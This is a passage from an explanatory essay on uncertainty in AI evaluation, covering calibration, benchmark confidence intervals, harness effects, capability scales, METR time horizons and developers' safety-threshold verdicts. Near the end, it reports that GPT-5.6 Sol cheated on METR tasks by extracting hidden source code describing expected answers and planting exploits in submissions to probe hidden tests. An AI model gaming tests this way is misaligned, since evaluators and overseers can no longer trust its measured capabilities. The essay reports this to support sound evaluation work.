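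Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) propose a less drastic change in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*. They keep ECE but measure it against the answers of randomly drawn raters, because someone who uses a classifier will often encounter one person's answer at a time. In a simulation, they mixed clear items with ambiguous ones on which raters split 70 to 30. Temperature scaling with majority labels cut ECE against the majority from 3.25% to 1.11%, but raised ECE against drawn answers from 6.26% to 9.64%. The remaining error was concentrated in the ambiguous items.

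The remedy is to fit the correction to the raters' individual answers instead of the majority label. One image classifier was tested on small photographs that about 51 people each had labelled. Its ECE was 4.3% after scaling with majority labels and 1.5% after scaling with the raters' answers. Using one randomly drawn answer per photograph worked as well as using all of them. This may help evaluators with small budgets, though the correction was fitted on 5,000 photographs.

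*Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves* (2025) explains that classifiers trained to match a consensus put most of their probability on one answer because training penalises any probability they put on the others. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) reports that, on items people disagree about, training on soft labels brings classifiers' probabilities closer to the share of people who chose each answer.

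### New cases and subgroups

Scores that are calibrated on one set of cases may not be calibrated on another. One reason, as with the Perspective scores, is that the meaning of a 0.7 changes with how common toxic comments are on a site. Another is that the items can differ in kind. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test in which a model answered each question several times. Its most common answer was taken as final, and its confidence was the average it had stated with that answer. The ECE was 17.6% on questions like those used in training and 30.5% on other questions. Extra training for calibration reduced these figures to 9.7% and 18.2%, so the ECE was still almost twice as high on the other questions.

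Errors can also hide within a single set. Suppose an evaluator gives 0.7 to 200 transcripts from two kinds of agent.

| Transcripts scored 0.7 | Number | Deceptive | Share deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agents | 100 | 90 | 0.9 |
| Customer-service agents | 100 | 50 | 0.5 |
| All | 200 | 140 | 0.7 |

The scores are perfectly calibrated overall and wrong by 0.2 for both kinds of agent.

Recalibration does not help here. The simplest form replaces each score with the share of positives among labelled items that had that score. In the ten-transcript example, it would turn 0.8 into 0.6 and improve the Brier score from 0.22 to 0.20. But a rule that uses only the score has to treat the 200 transcripts alike, because they all have a score of 0.7.

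Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires the scores to be approximately calibrated within every group on a chosen list, as well as overall. The groups may overlap, for example "coding agents" and "sessions longer than an hour". A typical procedure works like this:

1. Look for a group and a score at which the share of positives differs from the score by more than a set tolerance.
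2. Move the scores of those items towards the observed share.
3. Repeat until no such group and score remain.

Each correction reduces the squared error, so the process ends. In the example, it would assign scores of about 0.9 to the coding agents and 0.5 to the customer-service agents. The Brier score would improve from 0.21 to 0.17 because the scores would separate the two kinds of agent.

The evaluator needs enough labelled transcripts for every combination of group and score. With ten separate groups, ten score levels and 100 transcripts for each combination, she needs 10,000. She also has to decide which groups to list, which raises the reference class problem again. And if a new model behaves unlike anything in the labelled set, the scores for its transcripts may be miscalibrated in every group.

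### Why one launch can't be checked

Suppose a company launches a new model, 90% confident that it will cause no serious incident in its first year. The launch produces only one outcome, so there is no frequency to compare with 0.9, and it can't show whether the company is calibrated. As with a single transcript scored 0.7, one bad outcome would not prove the forecast wrong, because a single outcome can refute only a forecast of exactly 0 or 1.

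One outcome can still provide some evidence about which of two forecasters to trust. Suppose a critic had given the launch a 50% chance of a year without an incident, compared with the company's 90%. An incident would be five times as likely under the critic's forecast as under the company's. A year without one would favour the company, but only by 90 to 50, or 1.8 to 1.

A track record provides more evidence. If the company makes ten such forecasts at 0.9 and is perfectly calibrated, it will see two or more incidents about 26% of the time, so eight good launches out of ten would be weak evidence of miscalibration. Eighty good launches out of 100 would be much stronger evidence, because a calibrated company should expect 90, and 80 is more than three standard deviations below that. But no company launches 100 major models under comparable conditions, and even if one did, the models and the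 forecasters would have changed by the hundredth launch.

Companies can build records faster by forecasting smaller questions that have clear answers within weeks, such as whether outside testers will find a way around the safeguards in the first month, or whether more than 1% of sessions will trigger an alert. Dozens of such forecasts per launch would show whether events to which a team gives a probability of 0.9 happen about 90% of the time. The record would support the team's credence about the launch as a whole only as far as skill on the small questions carries over to the large one.

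That assumption is weakest for rare disasters. Fifty launches in a row without a disaster would have a 95% chance of happening if the risk per launch were 0.1%, and a 36% chance if it were 2%. We can't tell from that record which risk is the real one, although one is twenty times the other. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense similarly warn that standard calibration measures for automated systems miss actions that models take with very low probability.

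The company also can't test its low scores if it launches a model only when its confidence is at least 0.9. However long it keeps records, it never learns what would have happened if it had launched a model scored at 0.6, even though it used such scores to decide which models to hold back.

### Language models' own confidence

A language model's confidence is much easier to check than a company's, because models answer far more questions than companies launch models. Researchers mainly obtain a model's confidence by asking it to state a number, such as "80% sure", or by reading the probability it assigned to the tokens of its answer.

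Developers seldom publish calibration checks. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. These nine are examples rather than a full survey. OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 did include calibration results, which showed that training on human feedback made calibration worse.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, each with four options, and had them state a probability with every answer. A quarter of the questions were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. The worst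 model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

Murphy's split shows that the Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, which helps the models at the top. It also means that a perfectly calibrated model can score poorly. For example, a model that gets half the questions right and always states 50% is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.25. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score of someone who guesses at random and always states 25%. ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat this as a sign of poor calibration, but a calibrated model can score anywhere up to 0.25. Flash-Lite scored above that limit, so it is poorly calibrated.

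On the unknowable questions, several strong models gave 25% confidence, which is appropriate for guessing, but were right much more often than that. They were underconfident, perhaps because something in the wording or the options made the right answer easier to guess.

The scale on which models state their confidence also matters. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) found that six models asked for a confidence from 0 to 100 used only 15 to 28 different numbers. Each model's three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100 on 68% of questions and was right on only 79% of those. GPT-5.2 stated 95 most often, and was right 85% of the time when it did. *Always Tell Me The Odds* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) also describes language models' probability estimates as coarse and biased towards common numbers. A stated 95 may therefore be more a default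 answer than a measurement of the model's confidence.

Dai and Wang then compared different confidence scales. For every model they tested, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better on a scale from 0 to 20 than on one from 0 to 100. On an index where 1 means that confidence captures all the available information, GPT-5.2 rose from 0.92 to 0.95 and LLaMA-4-Maverick from 0.82 to 0.89. A scale from 0 to 5 was too coarse and did worst. When they raised the bottom of the scale to 60, the models' confidence scores stayed near the top instead of spreading over the new range.

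### Stated confidence against token probabilities

Earlier studies disagreed about whether stated confidence or token probability is better calibrated. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, suggest this is because the probability of an answer's tokens depends on the text before them, and researchers had measured it after different texts.

They tested five small open models on four sets of questions. In each of the 20 combinations, they kept the model's answers and stated confidence fixed and changed only the text before the answer when measuring its token probability. The average token probability was 0.149 when the answer followed the bare question and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it. In 8 of the 20 combinations, this change reversed whether stated confidence or token probability had the lower ECE.

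The prompt also affected how well the token probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.57 after the bare question and 0.76 after the original prompt, while stated confidence scored 0.70. Kim and Kang conclude that no prompt is neutral. A developer who wants a model to withhold doubtful answers should set the cut-off using the prompt the model will have in deployment.

Having models choose a lettered option instead of writing a free answer can reduce the problem. With lettered options, changing the text had a small effect on the ECE for four of the five models, and it never changed which measure ranked answers better.

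Stated confidence can depend more on the form of an answer than on whether it is correct. When Kim and Kang gave the models answers to rate, confidence was on average only 0.056 higher for a correct answer than for a plausible wrong one. Writing a correct answer in the standard form instead of an equally correct alternative form raised confidence by 0.114.

Models that take actions can show a larger gap between the two measures. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, studied a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI system picks it out and places it. The token probabilities of the system's actions averaged 0.97, but it was right only 53% of the time, for an ECE of 0.44. When the researchers asked it to rate how likely each candidate piece was to be the one described, the ECE was 0.15. But adding similar-looking pieces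 raised the error rate from 19% to 50% and barely changed the uncertainty in these ratings.

### Three ways to ask one model for a probability

All these studies compare confidence with labels. *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it* (Porcedda, 2026) instead uses statements whose exact probability is known. Its data set, Sys1Cal-v1, has 365 items based on 92 problems. For example, if a collection holds 800 "zors" and 200 "nifs" and someone draws one object at random, the probability that it is a zor is 0.8. Harder problems involve conditional probabilities or several updates with Bayes' rule. Many problems appear in several equivalent forms, such as a table, a ratio or a sentence.

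The main subject was Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe AI that returns probabilities instead of text. Jev accepts three types of question:

- Noul returns the probability that a statement is true.
- Choice returns a probability for each option on a list, here "True" and "False".
- Score returns a probability for each level on an ordered scale, here ten levels from "completely false" to "completely true". Porcedda gave the levels evenly spaced values from 0 to 1 and took the average, weighted by Jev's probabilities.

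He asked each question ten times and averaged the answers. The overlap in the table is 1 minus the distance between this average and the true probability, so 1 is perfect. The last column shows how much the answers differed between equivalent forms of a problem.

| Question type | Mean overlap | Mean difference between equivalent forms |
|---|---|---|
| Noul | 0.918 | 0.044 |
| Score | 0.886 | 0.066 |
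| Choice | 0.764 | 0.100 |

SemIf, an open-source model that answers only Choice questions, had a mean overlap of 0.629. Even uninformative answers can have a high mean overlap. If the true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a program that always answered 0.5 would have a mean overlap of 0.75, almost as high as Jev's for Choice.

For the Score result, Jev was asked "to what degree" a statement was true, but an object drawn from the collection either is a zor or is not, so there was no degree to report. Jev's answers were close to the probability instead. So an evaluator who asks a model how deceptive a transcript is can't assume from her wording that the answer will be a degree rather than a probability.

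Porcedda noticed that the Choice answers were distorted in a regular way, with too much probability on "True" for many items. He suggests that Jev behaves as if it had a third answer, "uncertain", and had to split that answer's probability between the other two. A curve based on this idea fits the Choice answers fairly well, and reversing it raises their mean overlap from 0.764 to 0.880. He fitted the curve to the same items, though without using the true probabilities. He accepts that the fit doesn't prove Jev represents a third answer internally.

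He also tried keeping the uncertain part as a range instead of sharing it out. He reports a median overlap for these ranges of 0.978 in his results and 0.971 in his conclusion, compared with 0.771 for the raw Choice answers. The comparison favors the ranges because they are 0.29 wide on average and count as fully correct whenever the true probability falls inside them.

The choice between these versions can change a decision. In Porcedda's example, acting wrongly has a loss of 100 and passing the case to a person has a loss of 45. Jev's raw Choice answer is 0.632, so acting as if the statement were true has the lowest expected loss, 36.8. The corrected answer is 0.40, so acting as if the statement were false has the lowest expected loss, 40. The range runs from 0.40 to 0.767, so acting either way could have an expected loss of 60 or more, and a cautious system would pass the case to a person.

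## Benchmark results, capability scales and their error bars

A benchmark percentage is a frequency. If a model answers 400 of a benchmark's 500 questions correctly, it scores 80%. As a description of the test, this resembles a shared-properties score. Many readers instead treat it as a class probability, an 80% chance that the model will answer the next question correctly. This reading is justified only if the next question resembles the benchmark's questions and the model runs under the same conditions.

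### One model, two harnesses

To take a test, a model needs a harness, which is the software, tools and instructions that connect it to the tasks. The harness determines, among other things, what information the model retains from one step to the next.

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to work out both the rules and the goal. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a report by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, gives two headline scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%, both published on the same day.

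The lower score comes from the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. Under it, Astra keeps only the notes it writes between steps. The higher score comes from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed for the model. These features preserve its hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations.

The two headline scores also come from different levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts. The full results separate the two effects.

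| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At max effort, changing the harness adds 36 points. The claim that Astra does much better when it reasons for longer is true only under the Standard harness, because reasoning effort makes almost no difference under the other.

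ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under equal conditions, and the Provider Adapter to find out how well a model does with its own company's tools. Both scores are valid, but comparing one model's Standard score with another's Provider Adapter score is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that news stories, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% on the Provider Adapter with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown how much the harness mattered for Sol. The two settings were retained reasoning and compression of long conversations.

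A model's percentage score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on how many actions it needs to complete each level, compared with the median for people who completed the same level. A model can therefore finish every game and still score below 100% if it takes too many actions.

*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is joint guidance on such choices by government testing bodies from nine countries and the European Union. It recommends always marking different models' answers the same way. How far to standardise prompts and settings depends on the purpose of the test, because a poorly suited prompt reveals little about what a model could do with a better one.

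### What a 95% confidence interval means

Suppose an evaluator treats her 500 questions as a random sample from a much larger set of similar questions. A different sample would have given a slightly different score. The standard error estimates the typical size of these differences:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error of a benchmark score is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. For a score of 80% on 500 questions, it is √(0.8 × 0.2/500) = 0.018, or 1.8 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 3.5 points, on each side of the score, so it runs from 76.5% to 83.5%.

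The 95% means that if many evaluators each drew 500 new questions and calculated an interval this way, about 95% of their intervals would contain the model's accuracy on the whole set.

The probability that this model's accuracy lies between 76.5% and 83.5% depends on what else the evaluator knows, so it may not be 95%. Suppose she already has results from 50,000 questions of the same kind, on which the model scored 76%. A model with that accuracy scores 80% or more on 500 questions about 2% of the time, so this is probably one of those times. The interval is still a correctly calculated 95% confidence interval, but she should be almost certain that the model's accuracy lies outside it.

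She needs a prior to get a probability about this particular model. If she starts by treating every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally likely, Bayes' rule gives a 95% probability that the accuracy is between 76.3% and 83.3%. That range is very close to the confidence interval, so the misreading often does little harm when there is no other evidence. For most models there is some, such as results on similar benchmarks.

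### Questions that come in groups

The standard error formula above assumes that the questions are independent. They aren't independent in a reading test with five questions about each passage, because one mistake in interpreting a passage may make all five answers wrong.

If every group has m questions and the correlation between results in the same group is ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). For 500 questions in groups of five with a correlation of 0.5, the factor is √(1 + 4 × 0.5) = 1.73. The margin rises from 3.5 to 6.1 points, and the interval becomes 73.9% to 86.1%. The test is then only as precise as one with 167 independent questions.

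Miller measured this effect on real benchmarks in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). At the time, companies usually printed the highest score in bold without testing whether the lead could be due to chance.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Increase in standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 times |
| MGSM (the same maths problems in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 times |
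| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 times |

Repeated answers to the same question also form a group. If the evaluator asks each of her 500 questions ten times and treats the results as 5,000 independent answers, she gets a margin of 1.1 points, which is too small. Repetition averages out the randomness in the model's answers, but it can't make up for having only 500 questions. In an example where question difficulty is spread evenly, Miller calculates that repetition can reduce the variance (the square of the standard error) by at most two-thirds.

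### What the questions are a sample of

Miller calls the larger set of questions a "super-population" and describes it as hypothetical. Benchmark authors normally write some questions, collect others and drop those that seem too easy or unclear, rather than drawing them at random from an existing collection. The larger set could therefore be all the questions these authors might have written, all questions in the subject, or all the questions that customers will ask, which is the reference class problem again. The interval is most plausible for the questions the authors might have written, but a company buying the model cares about the ones its customers will ask.

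*New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is performance on the wider set of similar questions.

Generalized accuracy needs a wider interval than benchmark accuracy because its estimate also depends on which questions happened to be chosen for the test. If the evaluator cares only about her 500 questions, and the model always gives the same answers to them, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80% and needs no interval. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, NIST found that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. There can therefore be good evidence that one model did better on a test without good evidence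 that it is better at similar questions.

NIST also shows that benchmarks with the same average score can have different kinds of variation. The models in its study averaged roughly 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are valid. The models answered repeated questions more consistently on the table problems, but their performance varied more from one question to another. Repeating questions would therefore narrow the interval more for Formal Fallacies, while adding new questions would help more for Penguins in a Table.

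Neither kind of interval accounts for the possibility that some official answers are wrong or that a model saw the questions during training, which can raise its score without making it better at new ones. NIST has launched a programme of tests on unpublished data, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The interval also assumes a fixed harness, so a margin of 3.5 points does not cover the 36 points that another harness could add.

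*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes a draft guide that NIST released in January 2026. ExecutiveGov reports that the draft recommends that evaluators include confidence intervals or standard errors and limit their claims to what the benchmark was meant to test.

### Comparing two models

Suppose a second model scores 77% on the same 500 questions, with an interval from 73.3% to 80.7%. This interval overlaps the first model's, but that doesn't mean the models are equally good.

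Because both models answered the same questions, the evaluator can compare them question by question. Suppose that, out of 500 questions, only the first model is right on 25, only the second is right on 10, and both are right or both wrong on the other 465. The first model leads by 15 questions, or 3 percentage points. The standard error of this difference is √(((25 + 10)/500 − 0.03²)/500) = 0.012, or 1.2 points, which gives a 95% interval from 0.7 to 5.3 points. The first model is probably better on questions of this kind.

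If the models had answered two separate sets of 500 questions, the same scores would give an interval from −2.1 to 8.1 points, so either model could be better. Comparing models on shared questions removes much of the chance variation from question selection, because a hard set lowers both scores.

Miller recommends this paired comparison and calculates that, under assumptions he considers reasonable, a benchmark needs about 969 independent questions to detect a real difference of 3 points 80% of the time. HumanEval, a well-known coding benchmark, has 164 questions.

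### From percentages to ability

Scores on different benchmarks can't be compared directly because the tests differ in difficulty. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists GPT-5 at 87% on OTIS Mock AIME, a practice version of a school mathematics competition, and at 25% on the much harder FrontierMath.

Psychologists deal with the same problem in human testing with item response theory. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* says this theory distinguishes true ability from test difficulty. The ability is latent, meaning testers never observe it directly.

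Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a similar model for AI systems:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. If C equals D, the expected score is 50%. The table shows the expected scores when α is 1.

| C − D | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
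|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% |

Each step to the right adds the same amount of capability and multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7, but it raises the score by 23 points in the middle of the table and by only 7 at the end. A benchmark is therefore of little use for telling models apart if they all score above 95% or all score below 5%.

Ho and colleagues estimated C, D and α by finding the values that best reproduced 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks. Two models can be compared even if they weren't tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks they were tested on. For example, if a third model was tested on both benchmarks, its scores help to show which was harder.

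### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which covers AI models with results on at least four benchmarks.

Someone has to choose the scale's zero and unit, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, because the predicted scores don't depend on either. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty leaves C − D unchanged, so the predicted scores stay the same. They also stay the same if every C and D is ten times as large and every α is a tenth as large. Ho and colleagues set zero at the difficulty of the WinoGrande benchmark. Epoch AI chose its scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 130 and GPT-5 has 150.

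The table compares three older models on both scales. The last two rows are calculated from the first three.

| | Ho and colleagues | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 125.7 |
| o1-mini (high effort) | 2.16 | 136.8 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 2.65 | 149.6 |
| GPT-5 divided by GPT-4 | 1.66 | 1.19 |
| o1-mini's position between GPT-4 (0) and GPT-5 (1) | 0.53 | 0.46 |

Percentage differences between scores on these two scales depend on where each scale puts its zero, so they don't measure how much more capable one model is than another, and "twice as capable" has no meaning. GPT-5's score, for example, is 66% higher than GPT-4's on one scale and 19% higher on the other.

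Changing the scale doesn't affect how differences between scores compare. On both scales, o1-mini is about halfway from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and the fraction would be identical if the scales came from the same fit to the same data. The index can therefore support claims that one model ranks above another, that one gap is larger than another, or that progress has become faster. It has no maximum, so it can't show how close a model is to the top.

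Epoch describes the scale as linear, meaning a 10-point gain should in theory be as impressive from 100 to 110 as from 140 to 150. The forum post *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the size of these steps comes from modelling assumptions, as it does for IQ.

The mathematics supports the objection. If c stands for e^C and d for e^D, the formula becomes:

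expected score = c^α / (c^α + d^α)

This version predicts the same scores, but capabilities of 1, 2 and 3 on the old scale become 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1. Equal steps on the old scale become growing steps on the new one, and no benchmark result could show which scale is right. A 10-point gain anywhere on the ECI has the same predicted effect on the odds of success on a given benchmark, but whether it is the same amount of "capability" depends on how capability is defined.

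Models with the same overall score can also differ in particular skills. In Epoch's 2025 data, one version of Claude Opus 4.1 and one of o3-mini both have an ECI of 138.6, but they scored 40% and 64% on OTIS Mock AIME. Ho and colleagues chose a single number for simplicity and accept that it can't fully describe a model's capabilities. They found that Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a software benchmark and worse on one that uses images.

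Error bars on a capability scale need a definition too. The ones in Ho and colleagues' chart show how far a model's estimated capability has to move before the fit to the data becomes 5% worse. There is no guarantee of how often they contain the right value, even though they look like 95% confidence intervals.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, expresses capability as a length of time. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, where length is how long the task takes people. The horizon is not how long the model can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out.

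The calculation has four steps:

1. Estimate how long people take to complete each task. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes a set of over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a full day.
2. Have the model attempt the tasks, and record how often it succeeds.
3. Fit a curve that relates the probability of success to the logarithm of the human time.
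4. Find the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the same S-shape as the one for benchmark scores:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(β × log₂(t/h)))

Here t is the human time for a task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β is the slope. Since log₂(t/h) is the number of doublings from h to t, β measures how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer.

On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. These two points determine the curve. Going from 27 to 289 minutes takes 3.42 doublings, over which the odds of success fall from 4:1 to 1:1. So β = (ln 4)/3.42 = 0.405, and each doubling of task length multiplies the odds by e^(−0.405), or about two-thirds.

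An 8-hour task is 0.73 doublings longer than the 50% horizon, so the predicted probability of success is 1/(1 + e^(0.405 × 0.73)) = 0.43.

| Time a person needs | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 90% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 40 hours | 22% |

The curve is shallow, so a model with a horizon of nearly five hours succeeds nine times out of ten only on tasks of about seven minutes or less. The last row is a guess about tasks too long for a person to finish in a day, and it holds only if the curve keeps its shape.

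The 43% is an average over 8-hour tasks like those in the test. The model might succeed at every attempt on 43% of these tasks and never on the rest, or it might have a 43% chance on each. Retrying a failed task is pointless in the first case but could well succeed in the second.

Time has a natural zero, so a four-hour horizon is twice as long as a two-hour one, but that doesn't make the model twice as capable. When Epoch launched its index, each doubling of the time horizon corresponded to a gain of about 5 points, regardless of the starting point. Equal ratios in time horizon therefore matched equal differences in index score, and the data don't establish either scale as the true measure of capability.

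The uncertainty in a horizon is also easier to understand as a ratio. METR estimated a horizon of 162 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. The upper end is much further from the estimate in minutes, but each end differs from it by a factor of 2.16.

### When the scoring rule matters more than the sample

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on a newer set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, and detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested on the same harness. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test or uses a forbidden method. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests.

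METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The usual rule counts cheating as failure, and under it the top of the confidence interval is eight times the bottom. Counting cheating as success makes the estimate at least 24 times as long. A larger sample of tasks would narrow the intervals but wouldn't settle what counts as success, because each interval is calculated under a single rule.

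Counting the attempts in which Sol cheated as failures makes the horizon too short if Sol could have completed some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes makes it too long if Sol relied on faults that exist only in the test. Leaving them out works if the remaining attempts are representative, but it left METR with no data for several of the informative long tasks, which is why the interval reaches 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

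METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. It also believes the harness's prompts and the tasks' exact wording can affect how often a model cheats, so a different harness could change all three figures.

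## Confidence in verdicts that a system is safe or dangerous

METR could publish three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol without endorsing any of them, but a company about to release a model has to choose one course of action. Developers define a threshold in advance, which describes a capability that would call for stronger safeguards. They then test the model and declare that it has crossed the threshold, that it hasn't, or that they can't rule it out.

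A verdict that a system is safe or dangerous combines a measurement, a degree of belief and a decision. For example, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results from hacking tasks on real, current software and hardware. Astra's success rate on the easy tasks was 63%, compared with 14% for Sol. The degree of belief is how strongly OpenAI believes, given results like these, that Astra meets its definition of "Critical" cyber capability. The decision is what OpenAI does in response, such as delaying the release.

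OpenAI defines a Critical model as one that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. No success rate on Irregular's tasks settles whether Astra fits that description. Some of the doubt is about what the definition covers, because "many" and "hardened" have borderline cases.

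### From test results to a threshold

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses CB-1 if it can significantly help people who have basic technical training make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It crosses CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons of this kind.

A system card is the report a developer publishes with a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 lists automated tests for each threshold and the result on each test that the company would consider notable.

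| Threshold | Test | Notable result | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CB-1 | Two long virology tasks | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| CB-1 | Virology questions with images | 0.221, the experts' average | 0.58 |
| CB-1 | Getting past the screening of DNA orders | All criteria met for 10 of 10 pathogens | 1 of 10 |
| CB-2 | Modelling and designing RNA sequences | Better than 75% of human participants | Reached |
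| CB-2 | Predicting which altered virus shells will assemble | Better than a specialised program | Reached |

Mythos 5.1 fell short on one of the CB-1 tests and reached the notable level on both CB-2 tests. Yet Anthropic treats CB-1 as crossed and CB-2 as not crossed, because it considers the CB-2 tests necessary but not sufficient and also relies on the judgment of people who worked with the model. Biologists rated the model's help on a scale from 0 to 4, with a median rating of 2. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. Nobody gave it a 4, the rating for a world-leading expert. Reviewers also found that it rarely produced new ideas and its plans were too optimistic until someone challenged them.

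A skilled user might work around such faults. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi raises this objection about an earlier Anthropic model that failed some research tasks partly because it sat idle for hours, which no competent user would have allowed. Anthropic answers that for Mythos 5.1, better prompts and tools reduce the faults, but the gaps in ideas and knowledge remain even with persistent effort.

Anthropic expresses its belief about CB-1 with varying confidence. In the summary, it judges that the model has CB-1 capabilities. Later, it concludes from the automated tests that the model "may cross" the threshold, and it explains that it has "conservatively treated" earlier models as having crossed it because full confidence is hard to reach. The summary alone would make Anthropic seem more confident than the full text does, though the safeguards are the same under every wording.

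Anthropic restricted access to Mythos 5.1's more sensitive biology capabilities even though it had concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model had not crossed CB-2.

### What OpenAI claimed about hacking

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, has a lower cyber threshold called "High". TechInformed describes a High model as one that could develop working remote attacks that exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or meaningfully assist complex, stealthy intrusions into company or industrial networks.

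The table traces OpenAI's wording from its *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026).

| Model | Threshold | Verdict | Belief it expresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | High | Does not reach it | The model is below the threshold |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | High | Treated as High, without definitive evidence | The model might be above it |
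| Astra, early August 2026 | Critical | Cannot rule it out | The model might be above it |
| Astra, 18 August 2026 | Critical | Preliminary evidence that it may meet it | There is some evidence that it is above |
| Astra, 1 September 2026 | Critical | "We now believe" that it meets it | The model is above it |

In its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI said it was treating the model as High capability as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model was capable enough for that label. Fortune (2026) quotes a post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, calling it the first model that "hits" High. The article then explains the label as what OpenAI believes the model can do, even though OpenAI had applied it as a precaution.

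The verdict on Astra changed after OpenAI ran more tests, so the September wording expresses higher confidence than the August wording. But Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in mid-August that OpenAI was already slowing the release because it could not rule out Critical capabilities. OpenAI therefore acted before it believed Astra had crossed the threshold.

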